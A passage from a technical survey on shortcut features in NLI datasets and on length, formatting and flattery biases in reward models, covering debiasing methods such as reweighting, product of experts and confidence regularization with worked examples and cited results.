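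They then split the examples into those with a feature and those without it, balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. For "!!", the model did about equally well on both. But a model trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on low-overlap pairs, where recognizing entailment takes different knowledge. Erasing information about overlap from a trained model's representations also sharply lowered accuracy on the hardest group of examples, while erasing information about "!!" had little effect.

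Necessary features also make challenge set scores harder to interpret. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on the non-entailment half of HANS but 93.6% on ordinary MNLI non-entailment pairs with high overlap. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so a low score can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

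The same test can be applied to preference data by asking whether changing one feature alone would change which response is better.

| Feature of a response | Would changing it alone change which response is better? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition or padding | It should not make the response better | Irrelevant |
| Additional relevant detail | Often, depending on what the prompt asks for | Necessary |
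| A numbered list | Yes for assembly instructions, rarely for a letter of condolence | Depends on the prompt |
| Praise for the user's question | Rarely | Irrelevant |
| Agreement with the user's claim | Yes, and the direction depends on whether the claim is true | Necessary |

Agreement resembles negation in that a model needs information about it to predict the label correctly. If a user says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, a good response agrees, and if the user says Sydney, a good response disagrees. A reward model with no information about agreement couldn't tell the good response from the bad one in either case.

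A response can be longer because of padding, which adds nothing, or detail, which may help. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the best length is shorter for a summary than for creative writing. No fixed bonus or penalty for length would fit both.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate padding from detail. In their main experiments, GPT-4 compared altered versions of its own responses with the ordinary ones. Responses repeated three times and responses filled with broad, unrelated details each won less than half of their comparisons. Responses written to be comprehensive won more often than ordinary ones, and concise responses won less often. The judge was therefore rewarding more than word count. But the study measured information by conditional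 entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, and this measure doesn't establish that readers needed the extra information.

### Biased sampling and biased labels

In NLI, anyone can check a label against the premise. In Gardner and colleagues' sampling model, every label is correct, and the bias comes from which examples are missing.

In preference data, the judge's choice is the label, and the judge may really prefer the longer response. Suppose a judge adds half a point of reward to the longer response. Between two equally good responses, the judge then picks the longer one with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. Assigning lengths at random would not remove this preference, because the judge applies it in every comparison. Whether the label is wrong depends on whether the reward model should predict the choices people make or the choices they would make after checking the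 responses carefully.

Human judges tend to choose longer responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation in many languages, reports that both people and language models slightly prefer longer responses, and that the preference is a little stronger in people. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the responses users preferred on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the others. In a dataset that GPT-4 judged, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 both favored bold text and lists, but only GPT-4 favored emojis and links. None of these comparisons holds quality constant, so some of the longer responses may have been better.

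Using expert judges doesn't remove the problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians, who also rated the responses on separate criteria. Surface features explained slightly more of the choices than ratings of harmlessness and accuracy did. The most preferred model received a failing harmlessness rating 18.0% of the time, compared with 6.8% for a model near the bottom of the ranking, though the models had not all answered the same questions. The surface features included length, but also ratings of clarity and completeness, which a clinician may reasonably value, so the result doesn't show that the clinicians rewarded mere style.

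### How far do reward models depart from human preferences?

One way to test whether a feature is a bias is to make two versions of a response that differ mainly in that feature, then compare which version people and models prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

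Bharadwaj and colleagues report skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. Suppose the human majority and a model each prefer the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs. Their skew is the same, but miscalibration is 0% if they prefer it in the same 50 pairs and 100% if the model prefers it in the other 50.

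The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Four reward models had an average miscalibration of 39.4% over the five features. For jargon and vagueness, it exceeded 50%, the rate expected from guessing. For flattery, the reward models' skew was close to people's, but the models disagreed with the majority on about 41% of pairs. Language models used as judges preferred the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

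The training data for these reward models contained milder patterns. When only one response in a pair had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. This suggests that training can amplify a weak pattern. The human preferences are uncertain because each is the majority vote of three people, and the prompts were single questions in English.

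Whether a preference for lists counts as a bias depends on the standard. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased rate on pairs that differ only in formatting, and by that standard an 89.5% preference for lists is a severe bias. But in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so miscalibration was only about 15%. Neither standard measures whether the lists helped anyone understand the answer.

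### Why preference data alone may not settle the question

Even if judges care only about quality, a reward model may be unable to learn this from their choices. Liu and colleagues prove it for an extreme case. Let $S$ be how much better the first response in a pair answers the prompt, and let $A$ be the difference in some artifact, such as length. Leaving out a noise term, the probability that the judge prefers the first response is

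$$P(C=1) = \sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$$

If the judge ignores the artifact, $\beta_a = 0$. Now suppose that quality and artifact are perfectly correlated, so that $A = \beta_{as} S + \alpha_a$. Then

$$\beta_s S + \alpha = (\beta_s - \beta_{as})S + A + (\alpha - \alpha_a)$$

The left side describes a judge who ignores the artifact, and the right side describes one who gives it a weight of 1. Both judges would make any given choice in the dataset with the same probability, so we can't distinguish them by collecting more data of this kind.

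For example, let $A = 2S$ and $\alpha = 0$. Then a judge who uses $3S$ and a judge who uses $S + A$ agree on every pair. If a new pair has equally good responses but one is padded, so that $S = 0$ and $A = 2$, the first judge is indifferent, while the second picks the padded response 88% of the time.

Real correlations are weaker. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones. With enough data, a model could in principle separate quality from length, but strong correlations still make this harder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect using truthfulness and instruction-following scores from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They labeled pairs with a known formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. In the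 out-of-distribution test pairs, the two scores were negatively correlated.

| Correlation in training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy (%) | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

In-distribution accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset. Both features are real signs of quality, so the difficulty isn't limited to superficial ones.

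### What can break the tie?

Liu and colleagues assume that, once quality is known, the artifact gives no further information about the correct label, and they add training pairs built to enforce this. The assumption describes how a reward model should behave, and no set of preference choices from judges who like length could confirm it. It also fits padding better than detail, since a reward model that ignored length entirely would misjudge answers to prompts that call for length.

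Other methods rely on different assumptions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that no attribute that matters affects a spurious one. Length often violates this, because covering more points makes a response longer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that quality can be recovered from several sources of data if the spurious features are the only ones that behave differently between sources and the reward depends on quality in the same way in all of them. The first condition fails if the judges in every source like long responses, because length then behaves the same way across sources and looks like part of quality.

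Better data collection can replace some of the assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the data must contain every combination of relevant features, but that responses that are both complete and concise are rare. Developers could generate such responses on purpose.

Who judges which prompts also matters. Medical experts may both ask questions that produce technical answers and like such answers more than other people do. One experiment simulated two groups of judges, one concerned with helpfulness and the other with harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models tested were just under 55% accurate at predicting a group's preferences on the other group's prompts. Mixing the prompts between the groups improved accuracy. But mixing and deliberate generation only help to measure what the judges prefer, including any preference for length.

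Judges can also give reasons for their preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard methods soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew, because the additional pairs reinforced the same spurious features. A method that also used the judges' reasons kept improving. The experiments used simulated robot tasks, where the reason for a preference is easier to state than it is for an essay.

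Rating qualities separately can also help distinguish bias from quality. Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting patterns in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately, than in data based on a single overall judgment. When a clinician preferred one response but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the preference before ranking the models. This can correct a biased label, which more comparisons of the same kind cannot do, but it requires deciding that harmlessness and accuracy matter more than whatever else the clinician liked about the response.

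## How does training against a known bias work?

Once developers have decided that a feature is a bias, they can train the model to rely on it less. NLI researchers published several ways to do this in 2019. Most start with a bias-only model, which predicts the label using only the suspect features. Its predictions are used to identify training examples that can be solved from those features alone, and the main model then learns less from those examples. After training, developers discard the bias-only model.

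### Building the bias-only model

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) targeted the word-overlap shortcuts that HANS tests. Their bias-only model was a linear classifier with five features: whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, what share of them do, and two measures of how similar the two sentences' words are in meaning.

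For artifacts in the hypothesis, the obvious bias-only model is a hypothesis-only classifier. But a bias-only model can also use the full input. For the version of SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the passages, Clark and colleagues used a model that favors whichever sentence shares the most distinctive words with the question.

A bias-only model can also be too accurate. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) compared three such models on SNLI. One used only the hypothesis and scored 61.8%. Another used handcrafted features for overlap, negation and length, and scored 76.7%. The third added up the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring their order, and scored 81.2%. A model that accurate has probably learned some real inference, which leaves the main model with less training signal for learning it.

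Many features suspected of biasing reward models are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text. A bias-only reward model could take any of these as its input.

### Reweighting

The simplest method gives each training example a weight. Let $b_y$ be the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label, and $p_y$ the probability that the main model assigns to it. The ordinary loss is $-\log p_y$. Reweighting changes it to

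$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-b_y)\log p_y$$

If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example keeps 10% of its usual weight. If it gives a probability of 0.2, the example keeps 80%.

Reweighting helps little when a shortcut rules out a label without identifying the correct one. Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding a number to each MNLI hypothesis that stood for the correct label only 3% of the time. The bias-only model could then eliminate one label and gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. On test data with random numbers, reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for product of experts.

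### Product of experts and residual fitting

Product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label $k$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \hat p_y$$

Suppose that a hypothesis contains "nobody," and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model gives each label a third, so the normalized product is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the pair is a contradiction, the loss is 0.22 instead of the 1.10 for the main model alone, so learning this example can reduce the loss only a little. If the pair is an entailment, the loss is 2.30, and the main model can lower it only by finding evidence in the sentences that outweighs "nobody."

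The gradient determines how strongly an example changes the main model. The gradient for the main model's score on label $k$ is $\hat p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the correct label and $\hat p_k$ otherwise. When the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient is zero, so the main model learns nothing from the example. When the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the main model trains as usual.

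He and colleagues arrived at the same method by a different route. They trained the main model to fit the residual, meaning whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained, by adding the two models' scores before converting them to probabilities. Since the conversion exponentiates the scores, adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities. Up to a constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y + \log \sum_k b_k\, p_k$$

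The second term is large when both models favor the same label, so minimizing it pushes them apart.

Residual fitting with the handcrafted features greatly improved BERT's performance on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail. Its F1 score for non-entailment rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for lexical overlap, from 0.4 to 41.2 for subsequences and from 11.9 to 61.0 for constituents. This score combines the share of non-entailments a model finds with how often its "non-entailment" answers are correct.

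He and colleagues also tested how many counterexamples the method needs. They added a label to the start of each SNLI hypothesis, making it correct for a set share of the training examples and random for the rest. When the share was 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points on test data where the added label was random, while the debiased models lost at most about 5. At 100%, the method must fail because a bias-only model that is always right leaves the main model with no gradient.

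### Learned-mixin

Multiplying the probabilities is only correct under a condition. Split the input $x$ into the bias features $x_b$ and everything else, $x_{-b}$. If the two parts are conditionally independent given the label, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x_{-b})\; p(y \mid x_b)}{p(y)}$$

Conditional independence means that, among examples with the same label, the bias features give no information about the rest of the input. In MNLI the labels are equally common, so $p(y)$ is the same for every label and cancels. The bias-only model supplies $p(y \mid x_b)$, so the main model learns $p(y \mid x_{-b})$, the prediction from the rest of the input.

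Clark and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. In 80% of their training examples, a token at the start of the hypothesis usually gave away the label, and in the other 20% it was random. A marker at the end of the hypothesis distinguished the two groups. The bias-only model had access only to the first token, but the main model could also use the marker. Where the token was random, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction, which left it biased against the label that the token stood for. It gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for a model that ignored the token.

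Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide for each input how much to trust the bias-only model:

$$\hat p_k \propto p_k\, b_k^{\,g(x)}, \qquad g(x) \ge 0$$

This is product of experts when $g(x)=1$ and ordinary training when $g(x)=0$. In the experiment with the marker, $g$ fell to almost exactly 0 where the token was random and averaged 1.91 elsewhere. Test accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts.

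With learned-mixin, the main model can set $g$ to 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the entropy of the distribution $b_k^{g(x)}$, rescaled to add up to 1. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, as they are when $g$ is 0, so the penalty keeps the bias-only model's predictions in use. On SQuAD with misleading sentences, the penalty raised the average $g$ from 0.13 to 5.16 and the F1 score from 42.3% to 51.8%, compared with 42.5% for ordinary training. On a test of questions about images, in which the most common answers differ between training and test data, accuracy was 39% with ordinary training, 49% with learned-mixin and 52% with learned-mixin plus the penalty.

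But they chose the strength of the penalty using results on the test sets, because they had no other data in which the shortcut failed. A developer who didn't know how the shortcut would fail might choose a worse value.

### Debiased focal loss and joint training

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the bias-only model and the main model at the same time. The bias-only model has its own loss, which doesn't update the parts the two models share, because otherwise the main model would learn the shortcut through those parts.

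They also proposed debiased focal loss, which generalizes reweighting:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-b_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives reweighting. Their default was 2, which reduces the weight of an example with $b_y = 0.8$ from 0.2 to 0.04.

Two groups tested these methods on HANS, using BERT and bias-only models with overlap features. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50%.

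| Training method | Clark and colleagues | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | – |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0 | – |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 66.2 | – |
| Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) | – | 69.3 |

The methods lowered MNLI scores by at most about 1.3 points. The more elaborate ones did no better than reweighting, but small differences in this table are weak evidence because HANS results vary a lot between training runs. For ordinary BERT, the standard deviation over four runs was 1.9 points.

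Product of experts did best on a fact-checking test in which every claim appears equally often with each label. It raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%, compared with 64.0% for debiased focal loss. It also extends easily to several biases by multiplying in one bias-only model for each. With one model for overlap and another for hypothesis artifacts, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.0% on HANS and from 77.6% to 78.6% on a hard subset of MNLI's development data.

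### Adversarial removal

The methods so far leave information about the shortcut inside the main model and reduce what it gains by using it. Adversarial removal tries to delete the information. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, used an NLI model that turns the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors. They attached an extra classifier, the adversary, which predicts the label from the hypothesis vector alone. The adversary minimizes its own loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hyp}}$, while the part of the model that produces the hypothesis vector minimizes

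$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLI}} - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hyp}}$$

The minus sign means this part learns to make the adversary fail. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" between the two flips the sign of the gradient.

The method had little success. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on SNLI's test set, and from 68.0% to 66.3% on the hard subset, where it was supposed to improve. The adversary failed, as intended, but when Belinkov and colleagues froze the hypothesis vectors and trained a new classifier on them, it scored almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The vectors still contained the information, in a form the adversary had not learned to use. Even with vectors from an untrained network, a classifier reached 63% accuracy, probably because the input word vectors already contained the clues.

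A companion paper gave this method a probabilistic justification. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, proposed to maximize the probability of the premise given the hypothesis and the label, which no model can do well without using the premise. By Bayes' rule, and treating the probability of a premise given only the hypothesis as constant, this means maximizing

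$$\log p(y \mid \text{premise, hypothesis}) - \log p(y \mid \text{hypothesis})$$

If a model ignores the premise, the two terms cancel and it gains nothing. Models trained on SNLI with an adjustable weight on the second term beat ordinarily trained models on 9 of 12 other NLI test sets, mostly by small margins.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues object that the features a hypothesis-only model uses, such as negation, can include information the task requires. Removing this information then harms the model even if the removal succeeds.

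### A 2026 replication on SNLI

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) tested product-of-experts training on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters. Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of test examples on which the main model agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

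Despite its title, the paper describes a form of reweighting. The method divides the loss on each example by $c^{1.5}$, where $c$ is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label, right or wrong. Examples on which that model is confidently wrong therefore get a low weight. Reweighting by $1-b_y$ and product of experts both give these examples a high weight, because they contradict the shortcut.

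The results are also hard to interpret. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The higher figure can't be right for this comparison, since a model with 57.7% accuracy and one with 89.1% must both be correct, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of the examples. If the lower figure is right, the model was much weaker than the hypothesis-only models of 2018, which scored 67–69%, and it probably missed many artifacts. Mathew also compared different exponents in a simulation rather than by training a model with each. The paper is therefore weak evidence about product of experts, though it suggests that mild reweighting reduces accuracy on SNLI only slightly.

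### The Bradley–Terry version

A preference pair has two possible outcomes, so product of experts takes a simple form for reward models. Let $m$ be the main model's reward margin and $m_b$ the margin of a bias-only reward model, for example one that scores responses by length. The two models give the chosen response probabilities $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(m_b)$, and they give the rejected response $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(-m_b)$. Multiplying and rescaling gives

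$$\hat p = \frac{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(m_b)}{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(m_b) + \sigma(-m)\,\sigma(-m_b)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+m_b)}} = \sigma(m+m_b)$$

The middle step uses $\sigma(-z)/\sigma(z) = e^{-z}$. The margins add, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(m+m_b)$, and its gradient with respect to the main margin $m$ has size $1-\sigma(m+m_b)$.

Suppose a length-only model gives the longer response a probability of 0.8. If the longer response was chosen, the bias margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the shorter one was chosen, its probability is 0.2 and the bias margin is −ln 4. The table shows the size of the gradient on the main margin, first when the main model is undecided and then when it has learned to give the chosen response a probability of 0.8 by itself.

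| Chosen response | Main margin | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Reweighting | Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Shorter | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Longer | ln 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shorter | ln 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

When the main margin is 0, product of experts and reweighting both give the pair with the shorter winner four times as much influence as the pair with the longer winner. The two methods diverge as the main model improves. When the main margin on the pair with the shorter winner reaches ln 4, reweighting gives that pair little remaining gradient, while product of experts still gives it a gradient of magnitude 0.50 because the main margin has only just canceled the bias margin.

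Suppose that the longer response wins in 80 of 100 pairs and that the main model initially gives both responses in each pair equal probability. Ordinary training gives 80 pushes of 0.5 towards longer responses and 20 pushes of 0.5 towards shorter ones. The totals are 40 and 10, so the model learns to favor longer responses. The totals are 16 and 16 with product of experts, and 8 and 8 with reweighting, so neither method pushes the model to start using length. With debiased focal loss, they are 1.6 and 6.4, so the model learns to favor shorter responses. If length were the only feature available, it would end up giving the shorter response a probability of 0.8. The default of $\gamma = 2$ that worked for NLI would overcorrect here.

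In real preference data, the correlation is often weaker. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which the chosen response was longer in 58% of test pairs. A bias-only model that used only which response was longer would have a margin of just 0.32 in either direction, and the gradients at a main margin of 0 would be 0.42 and 0.58. A model that used the actual lengths could be more confident about some pairs. It should be able to learn a curve, since Zhao and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model's rewards rose steadily with length for short responses and then leveled off.

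Learned-mixin also has a reward-modeling counterpart, whose total margin is $m + g\,m_b$. The trust $g$ may depend on the prompt and both responses, but it must stay the same when the responses are swapped, or the probabilities of the two outcomes would not add up to 1. A related method, ODIN, splits the reward into a quality part and a length part. As *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) explains, ODIN drops the length part before training the policy, much as product of experts drops the bias-only model.

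### Product of experts in a reward model

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied product of experts to length bias in reward models. They trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset and the related rm-static dataset. Their main models had about 7 billion parameters, and the bias-only model had 560 million.

Shen and colleagues depart from the NLI recipe by giving the bias-only model the whole text instead of a length feature, with random noise added to the vectors that represent the tokens. The noise blurs the meaning but leaves the length intact. They also gave this model a higher learning rate, since small models with high learning rates tend to learn simple patterns. But nothing in this design separates length from other simple patterns. The two models also learn together from one shared loss, whereas the bias-only models in NLI had their own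 loss.

The way they combine the models is different as well. Their formula for the combined reward is

$$\hat r = \text{softmax}\big(\log r_{\text{main}} + \log r_{\text{bias}}\big)$$

and the difference between two such rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry loss. This multiplies rewards, whereas the derivation above adds margins. Taken literally, it requires positive rewards, although Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero and are often negative. The softmax also keeps each combined reward between 0 and 1, so the margin can't exceed 1 and the predicted preference can't exceed 73%. The formula may be only a loose description of what their code does.

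The method reduced how much longer responses became during reinforcement learning. With Alpaca as the starting model and prompts from HH, responses grew 34% longer on average when trained against an ordinary reward model and 14% longer against the debiased one. Human judges preferred the debiased policy's responses to the ordinary policy's 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, though they compared only a small number of responses. GPT-4 preferred them 59.6% of the time. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.15 for the reward model based on Alpaca, and it fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for the one based on BLOOMZ.

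Accuracy on held-out HH pairs barely changed, rising from 66.9% to at most 67.5%. Across model sizes from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the bias-only model's accuracy was always within a point of the main model's. At the largest size it scored 66.7%, while always picking the longer response would score 58% on the similar data used by Zhao and colleagues, so the larger bias-only models had learned much more than length. The smallest, which matches the size used in the main experiments, scored 56.4%. A policy trained against the bias-only model alone produced responses about as long as those of a policy trained against the ordinary reward model, so length was at least part of what the bias-only model had learned.

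### Is length independent of quality?

For preference pairs, conditional independence would mean that, among pairs where the first response won, the difference in length gives no information about the difference in quality. This is doubtful because the detail that people prefer also takes more words, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*.

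Suppose that judges care only about completeness and choose the more complete response 80% of the time. The more complete response is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. The longer response then wins in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs, and a length-only model gives it a margin of ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The two models' margins for the more complete response should always sum to ln 4, or 1.39, so the main model must learn a margin of 0.34 when that response is longer and 2.43 when it is shorter.

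The simplest reward with these margins adds 1.39 points for being more complete and subtracts 1.05 for being longer. The length penalty remains after developers discard the length-only model, so the main model favors the shorter of two equally complete responses with a probability of 74%, although the judges didn't care about length. Ordinary training could have avoided this error with enough pairs in which the more complete response was shorter. The error has the same cause as the one Clark and colleagues produced with their marker, where the main model also learned to oppose the bias.

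Learned-mixin could solve the problem by setting $g$ to 0, but the entropy penalty discourages that. Removing information about the bias has a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues train a small network to predict a bias attribute, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal representations, and penalize the reward model for any information the network finds. In the example, a reward model that always recognized the more complete response would also reveal which response is longer in 90% of pairs, so it would be penalized even though its judgments were correct.

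The assumption is more plausible for some features than for others. An exclamation mark after "Sure" probably has little to do with how good the rest of the answer is. For length, developers could fit the bias-only model on pairs of equally good responses, such as an answer and a padded copy of it. The judges in the example would choose the padded copy half the time, so the bias margin would be 0 and training would not change the margin for completeness.

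## Does removing a shortcut lower accuracy on ordinary test data?

Every method in the previous section discourages a model from using a feature that predicts the label. The feature also predicts the label in held-out data from the same source, so a model that ignores it should lose some accuracy there.

### Why to expect a cost

Suppose a reward model detects a difference in quality between the two responses in 60% of pairs, and picks the chosen response in 90% of those. In the other 40%, it detects no difference, but the longer response is the chosen one 70% of the time. If the model picks the longer response in those pairs, its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82%. If it ignores length and picks at random instead, its accuracy drops to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%.

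The ranking of the two models depends on the test data:

| How often the longer response wins when quality doesn't decide | Accuracy using length | Accuracy ignoring length |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 74% |
| 50% | 74% | 74% |
| 30% | 66% | 74% |

If quality doesn't determine the preferred response in a share $u$ of pairs, and the longer response wins a share $q$ of those, using length adds $u(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$ to accuracy. Ignoring length therefore lowers accuracy only slightly when quality determines the preferred response in most pairs, or when length is only weakly correlated with preference in the rest.

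Debiasing can lower accuracy by more than this. The model may learn less from examples that the shortcut solves, even though they also contain legitimate evidence, or it may learn to do the opposite of the shortcut. In the example, a model that picked the shorter response whenever it couldn't choose by quality would score 66% on the ordinary data, 8 points lower than a model that guessed in those cases.

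### The cost in NLI

Utama and colleagues compared the main methods on BERT-base, training each one five times. With a hypothesis-only bias model, they obtained these accuracies on MNLI's matched development set and on the matched part of MNLI-hard:

| Training method | MNLI (%) | MNLI-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 76.8 |
| Product of experts | 83.5 | 79.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 80.5 | 79.2 |
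| Confidence regularization | 84.6 | 78.3 |

Product of experts raised accuracy by 3.0 points on the hard examples and lowered it by 0.8 points on the ordinary ones. Learned-mixin lowered accuracy on the ordinary examples by 3.8 points, perhaps because Utama and colleagues left its entropy penalty at the default strength.

They also examined where a product-of-experts model trained against word overlap lost accuracy. Most of the loss was on examples that the bias-only model could solve. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to its ordinary level, but the poor performance on HANS returned too. The worked example predicts this result if the model has lost only the shortcut. But Utama and colleagues suggest that the model got little training signal from those examples, and so had less training data in effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these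 explanations, because the bias-only model supplies the right answers on those examples either way.

Developers can adjust how much ordinary test accuracy they give up by adding the ordinary training loss to the debiasing loss. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh et al., 2020) used a small language model as the bias-only model. Product of experts lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 81.4% and raised average HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.8%. Adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 gave 83.3% on MNLI and 67.9% on HANS. This recovered more than half of the lost MNLI accuracy and kept most of the HANS gain, though HANS results varied by several points between runs.

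A bias-only model that is too capable can push the main model's accuracy on ordinary test data below chance. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 28% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%. On HANS, it scored 97% on the examples where word overlap misleads but only 3% on those where word overlap gives the right answer. The main model had learned to give different answers from the bias-only model, even where the bias-only model was right.

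### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularization to avoid lowering accuracy on ordinary test data. The model still learns from every example, but it learns to be less confident about those that a shortcut can solve.

They first train an ordinary model, called the teacher, and a bias-only model. Let $t_k$ be the teacher's probability for label $k$, and $b_y$ the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. They flatten the teacher's probabilities by

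$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}$$

and train a new model of the same size to reproduce them, with the loss $-\sum_k s_k \log p_k$. If $b_y$ is 0, the teacher's probabilities stay as they are. If it is 1, every label gets a third.

Suppose that the teacher gives entailment a probability of 0.90 for a pair that is in fact an entailment:

| Target probabilities | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
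|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, unscaled | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Scaled with $b_y = 0.2$ | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Scaled with $b_y = 0.8$ | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The order of the labels never changes, so the new model still learns that entailment is the best answer, even when the pair is easy to solve with the shortcut. With product of experts, it would learn little from that pair.

With a bias-only model for word overlap, confidence regularization raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MNLI accuracy unchanged at 84.3%. Product of experts did about as well on HANS (69.2%) but lost 1.6 points on MNLI's matched test set. The small MNLI gain in the earlier table, from 84.3% to 84.6%, is less certain because the same version scored lower than ordinary training on the test set (84.1% versus 84.6%). Utama and colleagues submitted only one trained model per method for that test.

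A new model trained on the teacher's unscaled probabilities scored 64.4% on HANS and 84.6% on MNLI. Copying a teacher, with no correction for the shortcut, thus accounts for 3.3 of the 8.0 points gained on HANS. It may also offset a small loss of accuracy on MNLI that the scaling would otherwise cause.

### Where it gains less than product of experts

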